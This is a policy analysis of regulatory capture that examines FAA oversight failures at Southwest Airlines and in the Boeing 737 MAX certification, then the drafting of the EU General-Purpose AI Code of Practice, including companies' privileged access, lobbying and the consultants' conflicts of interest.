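The FAA failed to act on a danger in its own air traffic system near Reagan National. In two other cases, the danger came from a company the FAA was supposed to police, and a cooperative arrangement weakened its oversight. An FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying aircraft that the airline should have grounded. Boeing employees approved parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and two of the new jets crashed.

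### How voluntary disclosure works

ASAP protects individual employees who report problems, while the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program protects the company. An airline that finds it has broken a rule can tell the FAA and avoid a penalty if it stops the violation and presents a comprehensive fix for its cause.

In 2007, an airline's principal maintenance inspector at the FAA supervised the agency's checks on the airline's maintenance. The same inspector accepted and closed the airline's disclosures, and the programme didn't require any manager to review these decisions.

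### Southwest's overdue inspections

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000 flights. These orders, called airworthiness directives, are legally binding, and an airline has to ground any aircraft that does not comply.

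Bobby Boutris, an FAA inspector assigned to Southwest, had worried since 2003 about how well the airline tracked these directives. The sequence below combines his testimony in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) with the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

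- **January 2004:** Boutris had found inconsistent records for Southwest's engines and wanted to send a formal letter of investigation. His supervisor, the principal maintenance inspector, allowed only a milder letter of concern.
- **2006:** Boutris found similar problems in the records of Southwest's 737-700s. The supervisor again refused a letter of investigation.
- **Early 2007:** The supervisor assigned Boutris to inspect how Southwest managed directives. Two Southwest managers asked the supervisor to take him off the job. Boutris complained to the office manager and kept the assignment.
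- **26 February:** Boutris told Southwest that he would also check the records of individual aircraft.
- **14 and 15 March:** Southwest discovered that 46 aircraft were overdue for crack inspections and told the supervisor the next day. He did not order the airline to ground them, and encouraged it to make a voluntary disclosure.
- **19 March:** The FAA accepted the disclosure. Southwest stated that it was now complying, which meant that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft.
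- **Until about 23 March:** Overdue aircraft kept flying. Southwest operated them on 1,451 flights after it first told the FAA, with about 145,000 passengers.

Several of the aircraft landed more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When the airline finally inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five. The Inspector General estimated that aircraft had flown in violation of the directive for up to nine months and carried six million passengers. The House committee's chairman, James Oberstar, counted 117 aircraft because he included 70 that were overdue for a different mandatory inspection.

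Southwest argued that nobody had been in danger. According to AIN (2008), Boeing considered the airline's ten-day plan for catching up on inspections technically valid and did not think it compromised the fleet's safety. An accident in those few days may have been unlikely. But Southwest couldn't know which aircraft had cracks until it inspected them, and the supervisor's job was to make the airline comply with the directive.

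Boutris believed that Southwest had searched its records only because he had said he was about to search them himself, which would make the disclosure less voluntary than it looked.

### How the case reached Congress

By April 2007, the FAA's own reviews had found that the supervisor was complicit in letting the aircraft fly, but the agency did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November. In response to an anonymous complaint about one of the inspectors who had raised concerns, the FAA removed him from oversight work for five months. The complaint was never substantiated. The office manager told investigators that the supervisor had said a Southwest representative filed it. The FAA moved the supervisor to another office, where he kept some oversight duties.

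Boutris and a second inspector, Douglas Peters, took their evidence to the House committee and testified on 3 April 2008. That spring the FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Oversight Hearing* (2008). The agency also audited other airlines' maintenance records, and several grounded aircraft while they checked compliance.

### Airlines as customers

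The Inspector General traced part of the problem to the Customer Service Initiative, which the FAA launched in 2003 after adopting ISO 9001, an international quality standard that stresses satisfying customers. The initiative defined the FAA's customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates, other services or information. In practice these were mostly airlines, repair stations and other businesses. Oberstar read the definition aloud at the hearing and objected that the FAA's only customer was the travelling public.

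The label matters because a manager who thinks of the airline as a customer may treat its complaint about a strict inspector as a sign of bad service. Something similar happened at Northwest Airlines. After the airline complained about an experienced inspector who had raised safety concerns, some of them valid, FAA managers gave him office duties and restricted his access to the airline's premises.

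The Inspector General made eight recommendations. The table gives the FAA's answers to the most important ones.

| Recommendation | FAA's response in June 2008 |
|---|---|
| Have a second person review each disclosure | Agreed, and already required a manager's signature |
| Check that the airline fixed the cause before accepting a repeat disclosure | Agreed |
| Stop former inspectors from representing an airline they used to inspect, for example for two years | Agreed, and began work on a two-year rule |
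| Alert managers to overdue inspections | Agreed to send alerts every quarter |
| Rotate supervisors | Refused. Moving principal inspectors every three years would cost $12 million a year |
| Create an independent body to investigate employees' safety concerns | Offered an internal reporting system |

The two-year rule was a response to a specific problem at Southwest. The manager who ran the airline's disclosures and its compliance with directives had been an FAA inspector under the same supervisor, and had moved from the FAA to Southwest in two weeks.

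The dispute over rotation is harder to judge because moving inspectors also damages cooperation. As a narrower alternative, the Inspector General suggested auditing offices for overly close relationships and reassigning only the inspectors who had them.

The problems went beyond one office. In 2009, the Inspector General told a Senate committee that the FAA had missed inspections at seven other major airlines, some by nearly two years, the Associated Press' *Investigator* (2009) reported. Auditors later examined Southwest again, after it had bought 88 used aircraft. According to AVweb's *DOT*, they wanted the people who certified such aircraft for the FAA to stop relying on the airline's summaries.

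### Was Southwest a case of capture?

This case easily meets the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. The directive defined the public interest precisely by requiring the airline to inspect each aircraft on time or ground it. The supervisor departed from the directive in the airline's favour and, if Boutris's account is accurate, had been softening enforcement for three years.

The third part, deliberate and effective action by the industry, is less certain. Southwest hired a former inspector as its link to the FAA, but companies also hire former inspectors for their knowledge. Southwest also tried to choose who would inspect it, but the attempt to remove Boutris failed, and the complaint against him came too late to explain the flights in March. The supervisor, not the airline, seems to have proposed the disclosure that spared Southwest a penalty. The two accounts do not establish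 why.

The missed inspections at seven other airlines also weaken the case against Southwest in particular, because they suggest that poor FAA management was a common cause. The Southwest case comes closer to capture than anything in CAST or ASIAS, but the evidence for the third part is incomplete. If it was capture, it was corrosive and largely local.

### When a regulator learns from disclosure

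In *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, Mills and Reiss (2014) describe the basic exchange in the FAA's disclosure programmes. The firm gets immunity or milder enforcement, and the regulator gets information about risks and violations. The regulator can also learn things that no single report contains, such as how seriously an airline takes safety.

The FAA had the information it needed for this kind of learning at Southwest but didn't use it. Between December 2006 and June 2008, the airline violated four directives eight times. The FAA kept accepting the airline's disclosures, each of which could seem honest on its own, even though together they showed that the promised fixes weren't working. Its inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999 and had left 21 key inspections undone for at least five years, so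 they had little independent evidence to check the airline's reports against.

Mills thinks a penalty must remain possible. He told Federal News Network, in *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA*, that without the threat of a fine a company has no incentive to disclose. Boutris's suspicion about why Southwest searched its records is consistent with this view. In a study of three FAA programmes, Mills concluded that they make a worthwhile contribution to safety as a complement to ordinary enforcement, not a replacement for it.

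Mills also credits the FAA with having a dedicated office for its voluntary programmes, which issues guidance and answers questions. But Southwest shows that a headquarters office can write good guidance and still not know what one supervisor is doing with it. Trust also has limits. Mills and Reiss (2017), in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, note that collaboration often relies on a free flow of information, which requires trust. The supervisor at Southwest trusted the airline, but he either didn't check whether it had grounded the aircraft or, worse, knew that it hadn't. The two inspectors and Southwest officials told investigators that he knew.

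The threat of a penalty may have weakened since then. Werfelman (2018), in *Philosophizing About Compliance*, reported that FAA enforcement actions fell sharply after the agency began to favour corrective action over penalties. Fewer penalties could mean that airlines were fixing problems sooner or that inspectors were letting more of them pass, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

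### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA has to find that the design meets its safety rules. US law allows the agency to delegate some of this work to qualified private individuals. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA gave Boeing authority over parts of the 737 MAX's certification. A unit of Boeing employees examined designs and decided on the agency's behalf whether they complied with the rules. A small FAA office oversaw the unit and made the decisions that the agency had not delegated.

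The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after the same kind of failure. The two accidents killed 346 people aboard.

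Democratic staff of the House committee investigated for 18 months, obtained about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Their report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes several occasions when Boeing kept important facts to itself:

- In 2013, Boeing planned to present MCAS as part of an existing function, to avoid stricter certification and effects on pilot training. One of the employees representing the FAA agreed with the plan.
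- A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, though no rule required it to.
- In 2016, an employee representing the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. These were the failures that later contributed to both crashes. The employee didn't pass the concerns to the FAA.
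- Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it learned that an alert meant to warn of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of them.

A separate panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had reviewed the MAX's flight controls in 2019. It included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and none of its FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel reported signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who performed certification work. It recommended that these employees be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment or of breaking procedure.

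Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the panel thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed work was adequate. The agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash.

### Capture, concealment or thin staffing?

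The House staff called the FAA's failure a result of "regulatory capture". Carpenter and Moss's test gives a more mixed answer.

The public interest is harder to define in the 737 MAX case than in the Southwest case. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the international panel agreed that they had followed the procedure for changes to an existing aircraft. If the public interest means following the rules, that part of the process served it. A better definition would require the FAA to know about safety-critical features and judge them independently, and oversight of MCAS clearly fell short of that.

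Boeing deliberately played down MCAS, which seems to have reduced the scrutiny the system received. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the system. But hiding facts from a regulator is different from controlling it, since a firm hides things when it expects the regulator to object. In the sulphur game, this is evasion by the firm, which does not require a sympathetic regulator.

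The evidence of capture is stronger where the FAA knew the facts and still sided with the company. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that FAA officials documented cases in which managers overruled the agency's experts at Boeing's request. The experts had concluded that certain Boeing designs were potentially unsafe and broke FAA rules. If the experts were right, these cases meet all three parts of the test, although they concerned safety issues other than MCAS. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents believed that the agency delegated too much certification work, and 49 percent that it would not address safety concerns.

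Boeing also appears to have influenced the FAA after the crashes. To decide whether the MAX could fly again, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A Senate staff investigation found that Boeing inappropriately influenced these tests, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Error and weak staffing can explain much of the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists on the project, and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects. The FAA also had very few experts on how people interact with machines, which was central to both accidents. Boeing had first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but the certification documents did not fully reflect these changes. The assumption that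 pilots would respond quickly came partly from the FAA's guidance, so Boeing did not have to corrupt anyone to get it accepted.

This explanation convincingly accounts for the FAA's failure to understand MCAS, but not for the 2013 plan or the overruled experts. Weak staffing also makes it easier for a company to influence its regulator, because a regulator that cannot do its own analysis has to rely on the company's. The international panel found the documents on MCAS so extensive and fragmented that it was hard to assess whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. This resembles Wagner's information capture, in which officials lose control of a decision even if nobody intends it.

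### Delegation after the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Two months after it became law, a report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General again criticised how the FAA had certified the MAX. The House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, promised to make the FAA carry out the act without delay (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021).

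The reforms changed delegation but did not end it. When the FAA approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The FAA (2026) also required changes to the flight-control software, crew alerts and engine anti-ice system in response to the act and NTSB recommendations. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reported that the agency approved the larger MAX 10 in October.

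Boeing has also regained another delegated task, issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before an airline can fly it. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's general authority for three years. That September, the FAA (2025) allowed Boeing to issue certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. After reviewing eight months of data, the agency concluded that its inspectors and Boeing's had comparable findings on production quality. Boeing has issued certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft since 20 July 2026, according to the FAA (2026).

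Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare the two groups, because both checked aircraft from the same production lines over the same period. But Boeing knew that the FAA was watching, so its unit had a strong reason to be careful. The comparison also tested whether Boeing had built each aircraft properly, but the flaw in MCAS was in its design, so even a perfectly built MAX would have had it in 2018.

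Taking certification work back from a company does not guarantee better results either. In January 2024, while the FAA was issuing the MAX's certificates itself, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA then capped production at 38 aircraft a month, and in September 2025 it sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations that included the blowout, according to AM 590 The Answer's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*.

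### How these arrangements differed from CAST

In both cases, one firm dealt with one FAA office. On CAST, an airline that wants to play down a hazard has to convince its competitors, the manufacturers and the unions as well as the regulator. Southwest needed only one supervisor to go along. The office overseeing Boeing knew much less about the aircraft than the company did, and no rival manufacturer could review and question the design.

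The decisions also differed from those CAST makes. CAST studies types of accidents, and its members can admit to a problem without immediately losing the right to fly. Southwest's disclosure raised the question of whether to ground 46 aircraft immediately. Boeing's employees had to decide whether the design passed while the company was under heavy pressure to compete with the new Airbus A320neo. In both cases, an honest answer could immediately cost one company a lot of money, which is when the interests of regulator and firm diverge most.

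None of the participants had independent power to object. Pilots' unions sit on CAST, but Boeing did not tell MAX pilots that MCAS existed, so their unions couldn't ask how it behaved. Boutris, Peters and the Boeing employee who raised concerns in 2016 did some of a third party's work as insiders, with much less protection. The two inspectors succeeded only after they went to Congress. At the 2008 hearing, John Mica, the committee's senior Republican and a supporter of self-reporting, said the system needed an independent check on "those who are doing the checking".

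Boeing and the FAA were both members of CAST while Boeing was developing the MAX. CAST had adopted measures to prevent loss of control that covered automatic flight controls and alerts on new designs. But the FAA certified the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967, and CAST had no part in that decision.

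## Who drafted the EU Code of Practice, and who had access to the drafters

The FAA's partnerships mostly study accidents or check compliance with existing rules. For the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), the EU asked companies to help shape the rules they would have to follow. Independent experts wrote the text, so a company's influence depended on its access to them and on what it could offer or withhold.

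### What Article 56 requires

The AI Act gives providers broad duties but few details of how to fulfil them. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and respect copyright law. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to help draw up codes of practice that add detail to the Act's rules. A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including which systemic risks exist and how to assess and manage them. It should also set specific objectives and take account of the interests of everyone affected.

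The article gives providers a stronger position than other participants. The AI Office may invite all providers to help draw up a code, while civil society groups, academics and other experts "may support the process". The law would have allowed a much narrower process than the one the AI Office ran. According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the office first planned a closed process but opened it after public and political pressure.

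EU product laws usually rely on harmonised standards, detailed rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Industry experts do most of the writing, so this route would also have involved companies closely. Authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the law, which is called a "presumption of conformity".

The Act allowed 12 months before its duties for general-purpose models applied, which is less time than standards take to write. There was also little established practice to standardize, because only a handful of models had passed the Act's threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵ calculations during training) and formal risk management was not yet common among their developers. Lawmakers therefore chose a code, which CSIS expected to last only until standards were ready.

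Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories simpler compliance, with more predictability and less paperwork, because it would focus its enforcement on whether they followed the Code. A provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

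Only a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity, so signing the code does not create one. The Commission can give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, and CSIS expected general validity to have a similar effect. The Commission could also use an implementing act to impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

### From consultation to publication

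On 30 July 2024, the European Commission opened a consultation and invited companies, other organisations and independent experts to take part in drafting the Code. They had less than four weeks in August to apply. The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to a Commission notice reposted in Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs from those who applied. They combined the submissions and wrote the drafts, in four working groups:

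- **Transparency and copyright,** for all providers, under the computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the law professor Alexander Peukert.
- **Identifying and assessing systemic risk,** under the AI researcher Matthias Samwald.
- **Technical measures against systemic risk,** under Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning.
- **Risk management and governance inside companies,** under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

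The plan was to produce three drafts and a final version in about seven months. The table follows the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the notices that accompanied each draft.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 participants attend the first online plenary |
| 23 October | The chairs hold the first workshop for model providers |
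| 14 November | First draft, with two weeks for comments |
| 19 December | Second draft, with comments due on 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due on 30 March |
| 2 May | The legal deadline for the Code passes |
| 10 July | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 2 August | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |

Participants sent 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs had three weeks to read them between the close of comments and the release of the second draft.

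The drafting fell behind schedule in the new year. The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but the chairs wanted more time, according to *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, a commentary on the second draft. By the end of April, the Code could no longer meet its May deadline either. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* attributed the delay to widespread criticism and an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies. The Code came out ten weeks late, which left companies 23 days to read it before their legal duties began.

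### Who took part

Accounts differ on who took part. CSIS reports that more than two-thirds of those at the first plenary were academics and individual experts, while 4 percent came from model providers and 21 percent from other industry. But the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy groups, complained that nearly half the participants came from industry and only 11 percent from civil society.

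These figures cannot describe the same group, because academics and individual experts alone would leave less than a third of the places for everyone else. The European Partnership for Democracy may have counted only organisations, or counted at a later stage. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts the total at more than 1,000, while *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, puts it at more than 1,400.

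Participants could not easily check who else was taking part, because the AI Office did not give them a full list of names. Nicole Pfister Fetz, who heads the European Writers' Council, asked for one and didn't get it. During the online meetings she wrote down every name she saw, then looked people up afterwards to find out who might share her concerns. Large companies had less need of a list because they could already coordinate through trade associations.

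### Two routes to the chairs

Pfister Fetz's account comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German organisation LobbyControl in April 2025. The investigation is the most detailed public account of how the different participants could reach the chairs. The table combines its findings with those from other sources.

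| | Model providers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | A little over 30, including 15 from the United States | About 350 |
| Meetings with the chairs | Closed workshops in each drafting round, plus all the open meetings | Large online meetings, plus one workshop for civil society after the third draft |
| Chance to speak | Direct discussion with the chairs | Ten preselected speakers per meeting |
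| Questions | Direct discussion with the chairs | Submitted in advance through an online platform; the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes |
| Written comments | On every draft | On every draft |

MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports a limit of ten speakers per meeting. The working groups held five meetings on the second draft in January 2025, so about 1,000 participants had at most 50 chances to speak. Everyone else was muted and could respond only with emojis, according to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression. The Commission describes such meetings more favourably, as a chance to give spoken feedback, question the chairs and answer their polls.

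The timing of the workshops also favoured providers. They met the chairs three weeks before the first draft appeared and were on their fourth round by late March 2025. The civil society workshop came only after the third draft, when the chairs told participants that only minor changes were possible, according to van der Geest. The European Commission had presented the extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on others' models as a way to allow "even more targeted interactions" (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

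Civil society groups also had fewer people working on the Code. Many relied on one or two staff to follow all the working groups, and some had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the draft they wanted to discuss. Groups with little money faced the same problem in the US rulemaking that Wagner studied.

### Why the Commission held closed workshops

Before the first workshop, the European Commission explained that it was holding the workshops because providers are the main companies the Code addresses, and it called direct discussion between them and the chairs crucial (*First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). The workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it.

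This is a reasonable case for holding such meetings. Only the companies know how they test a model before release, how long the tests take and which security measures would slow their engineers down. A chair who wants to know whether a measure is feasible has to ask them, and they are unlikely to describe their weaknesses in front of competitors, journalists and several hundred strangers. But competitors also attended the workshops, so the most sensitive information may not have come up there either.

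It is harder to justify keeping what was discussed from the other participants. The Commission promised them all high-level minutes of the workshops, and repeated the promise in December 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said in April 2025 that the minutes had never arrived. If they are right, an independent expert had no chance to challenge a company that told the chairs a test was impossible. On CAST, the pilots' unions hear the airlines' arguments about what is practical and can answer them.

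Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return. CSIS was more doubtful. Soon after the first draft appeared, it predicted that the frank exchanges would happen in the provider workshops, which could make the other groups less relevant.

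Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other participants did outnumber developers, and this mattered in the open meetings, where participants voted on which questions the chairs should answer. But nobody voted on the text of the Code, and developers could also speak to the chairs in the workshops, where they were not outnumbered.

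When the investigation appeared, a Commission spokesperson denied that anybody had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe provider workshops that other participants could not attend.

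### How strong the evidence on access is

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their investigation on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and several of their sources are anonymous people from civil society who had reason to feel left out. The investigation quotes no chair and no company representative on what happened in the workshops. The Commission and the AI Office had not replied to the groups' questions by publication.

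Even so, the Commission's notices or independent accounts confirm the main facts about the workshops and speaking slots. The claims about the missing minutes and about the AI Office sometimes avoiding controversial questions rest only on the investigation's sources. The investigation's complaint that the third draft came nearly a month late without communication from the AI Office seems overstated, because the commentary on the second draft refers to a new Commission timeline that announced the delay.

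The lobby papers are good evidence of what companies wanted. Google and Microsoft made one request in identical words, which suggests that they coordinated. The papers don't show what persuaded the chairs, who may have agreed with a company's argument or heard the same point from an academic. Better access alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

In a letter accompanying the first draft, the chairs (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues) wrote that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible" and to share their thinking early. They published three drafts, which let outsiders see how the text was changing. They had less control over the schedule and over who attended which meeting, because the AI Office organised the process.

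Some participants had a better experience than the critics. The Partnership on AI reports in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that it contributed to all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts. But technology companies founded this non-profit, so it was better connected than a typical civil society group. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, described the process as "transparent" and "inclusive". It also recommended that the AI Office help publish a review covering which meetings should be closed and how to handle lobbying by powerful companies.

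Other critics thought the independent experts had too much power. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025) objected that academics, many without legal expertise or experience of technical standards, were leading the work without binding procedural rules. It also claimed that they had no input from the European Parliament and no oversight from member states. This is overstated, because the chairs had presented their work to both in late 2024, although a presentation gives much less control than a right to approve or reject a draft. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on a technology industry association's blog, also urged member states and members of the Parliament to step in and improve a rushed process.

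### The last months

The drafting became much less open after comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025. According to MediaLaws, the chairs paused and consulted providers. Other participants had no further draft to comment on before the final text came out in July.

In late June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit. They argued that the Commission risked setting aside the work of 1,000 participants to please a handful of companies.

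After publication, five members of the European Parliament made a similar charge in a letter quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. They complained that "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft" while the Parliament was not consulted on significant late changes. One of the five, Brando Benifei, had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

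The two accounts agree that companies saw a text that others did not. They disagree about which companies had it, since "most providers" would include European companies as well as a few American ones. The word "reportedly" suggests that the lawmakers were relying on what others had told them. Gardhouse and colleagues later wrote that industry participation significantly shaped the Code, but this is not independent confirmation, because Oueslati co-wrote that paper and it cites his article with Nemitz.

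If the accounts are right, late access was probably more useful to companies than all the earlier workshops. A company that comments on the last version knows exactly which words it needs to change, and nobody else gets a chance to object, whereas a point made about a November draft has to survive several rounds of objections.

The US government applied pressure at the same time. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs against countries that taxed or fined US technology companies. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the EU would weaken its AI rules in response to the companies and the administration. In April, the Commission confirmed that the US Mission to the EU had sent it a letter opposing the Code. According to a Bloomberg report cited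 by Corporate Europe Observatory, the Mission called the Code too burdensome and pressed the EU to pause the Act itself.

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that technology companies had used the US government to fight EU rules. The companies and the administration wanted similar things, but the administration had its own reasons to oppose foreign regulation of US firms, and the letter alone doesn't show that any company asked for it. In early July, the heads of leading European companies also lobbied, calling for a two-year delay to the Act and the Code.

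### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired outside help to run the process. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to companies the Code would cover:

- Microsoft had selected Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Wavestone also worked with Google and Amazon.
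- Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to its research priorities.

According to the investigation's sources, the consultants organised meetings, collected participants' questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Most of this is routine administration, but summarising is more sensitive because a summary can leave out an argument without anyone noticing. With hundreds of submissions and only a few weeks between drafts, the chairs may have relied on summaries for many of them. There is no evidence that the consultants distorted anything. Wavestone would not discuss its tasks, and the other two organisations did not respond to questions.

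Commercial ties do not automatically disqualify a contractor. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion over whom it hires. He thought the ties could be politically problematic even if they were legal, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a vested commercial interest in the subject of its contract (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that could harm the work.

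The groups had a helpful precedent. In 2020 the Commission had hired the asset manager BlackRock to study how banking supervision should treat environmental and social risks. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case* reported the European Ombudsman's conclusion that the Commission should have been more vigilant about BlackRock's possible conflict of interest. In a later case, the Commission itself ended a contract with a consultancy that specialised in competition law because people might see the result as biased. The Ombudsman then closed that inquiry and welcomed changes to the Commission's guidance on such conflicts.

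The complaint about the Code has no known outcome. In spring 2026, the Ombudsman listed three current inquiries into AI and the EU administration, none of them about the consultants (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). One concerns possible gaps between the Code and the Act, such as the reporting of energy use. Even a favourable decision would have come too late to affect the drafting, because the Commission published the Code about five weeks after the groups announced their complaint.

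### The bargaining power of a signature

Providers also had leverage because only they could sign the Code. A voluntary code that no major provider signed would have embarrassed the Commission. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters would give them "enough to get them to sign". Providers were to have the opportunity at the closing plenary to say whether they expected to use the Code.

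To see how the bargaining works, suppose a provider would spend €12 million a year to follow a strict code and €8 million to follow a weak one. If it doesn't sign, it would spend €10 million to prove in its own way that it complies with the Act.

| | Cost of the strict code | Cost of the weak code | Cost of not signing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator accepts the provider's own method easily | €12 million | €8 million | €10 million | The provider signs only the weak code |
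| The regulator examines the provider's own method closely | €12 million | €8 million | €13 million | The provider signs either code |

In the first row, a regulator has to weaken the code to get the provider's signature. In the second, it can get the signature and keep the text strict, because it has made refusing worse for the provider. The provider's bargaining power therefore depends on how bad it expects the consequences of refusing to be.

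The Commission had ways to increase the pressure on companies to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that it could have given the Code, possibly in a stricter version, general validity without any signatures. Non-signers would still have had to demonstrate measures as effective as the Code's. Nemitz and Oueslati also expected US courts to treat a refusal to sign as evidence of negligence if a model later caused harm, but nobody had yet brought such a case.

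These threats were weaker than they appeared. The Commission could not enforce the rules for new models until August 2026, so a company that refused to sign faced no penalty in the first year. Common rules needed a formal procedure involving the member states, and by spring 2025 there was little time to complete one before August that year. Companies also wanted to know what the law required, so the delay hurt both sides, but the Commission had publicly committed itself to the date.

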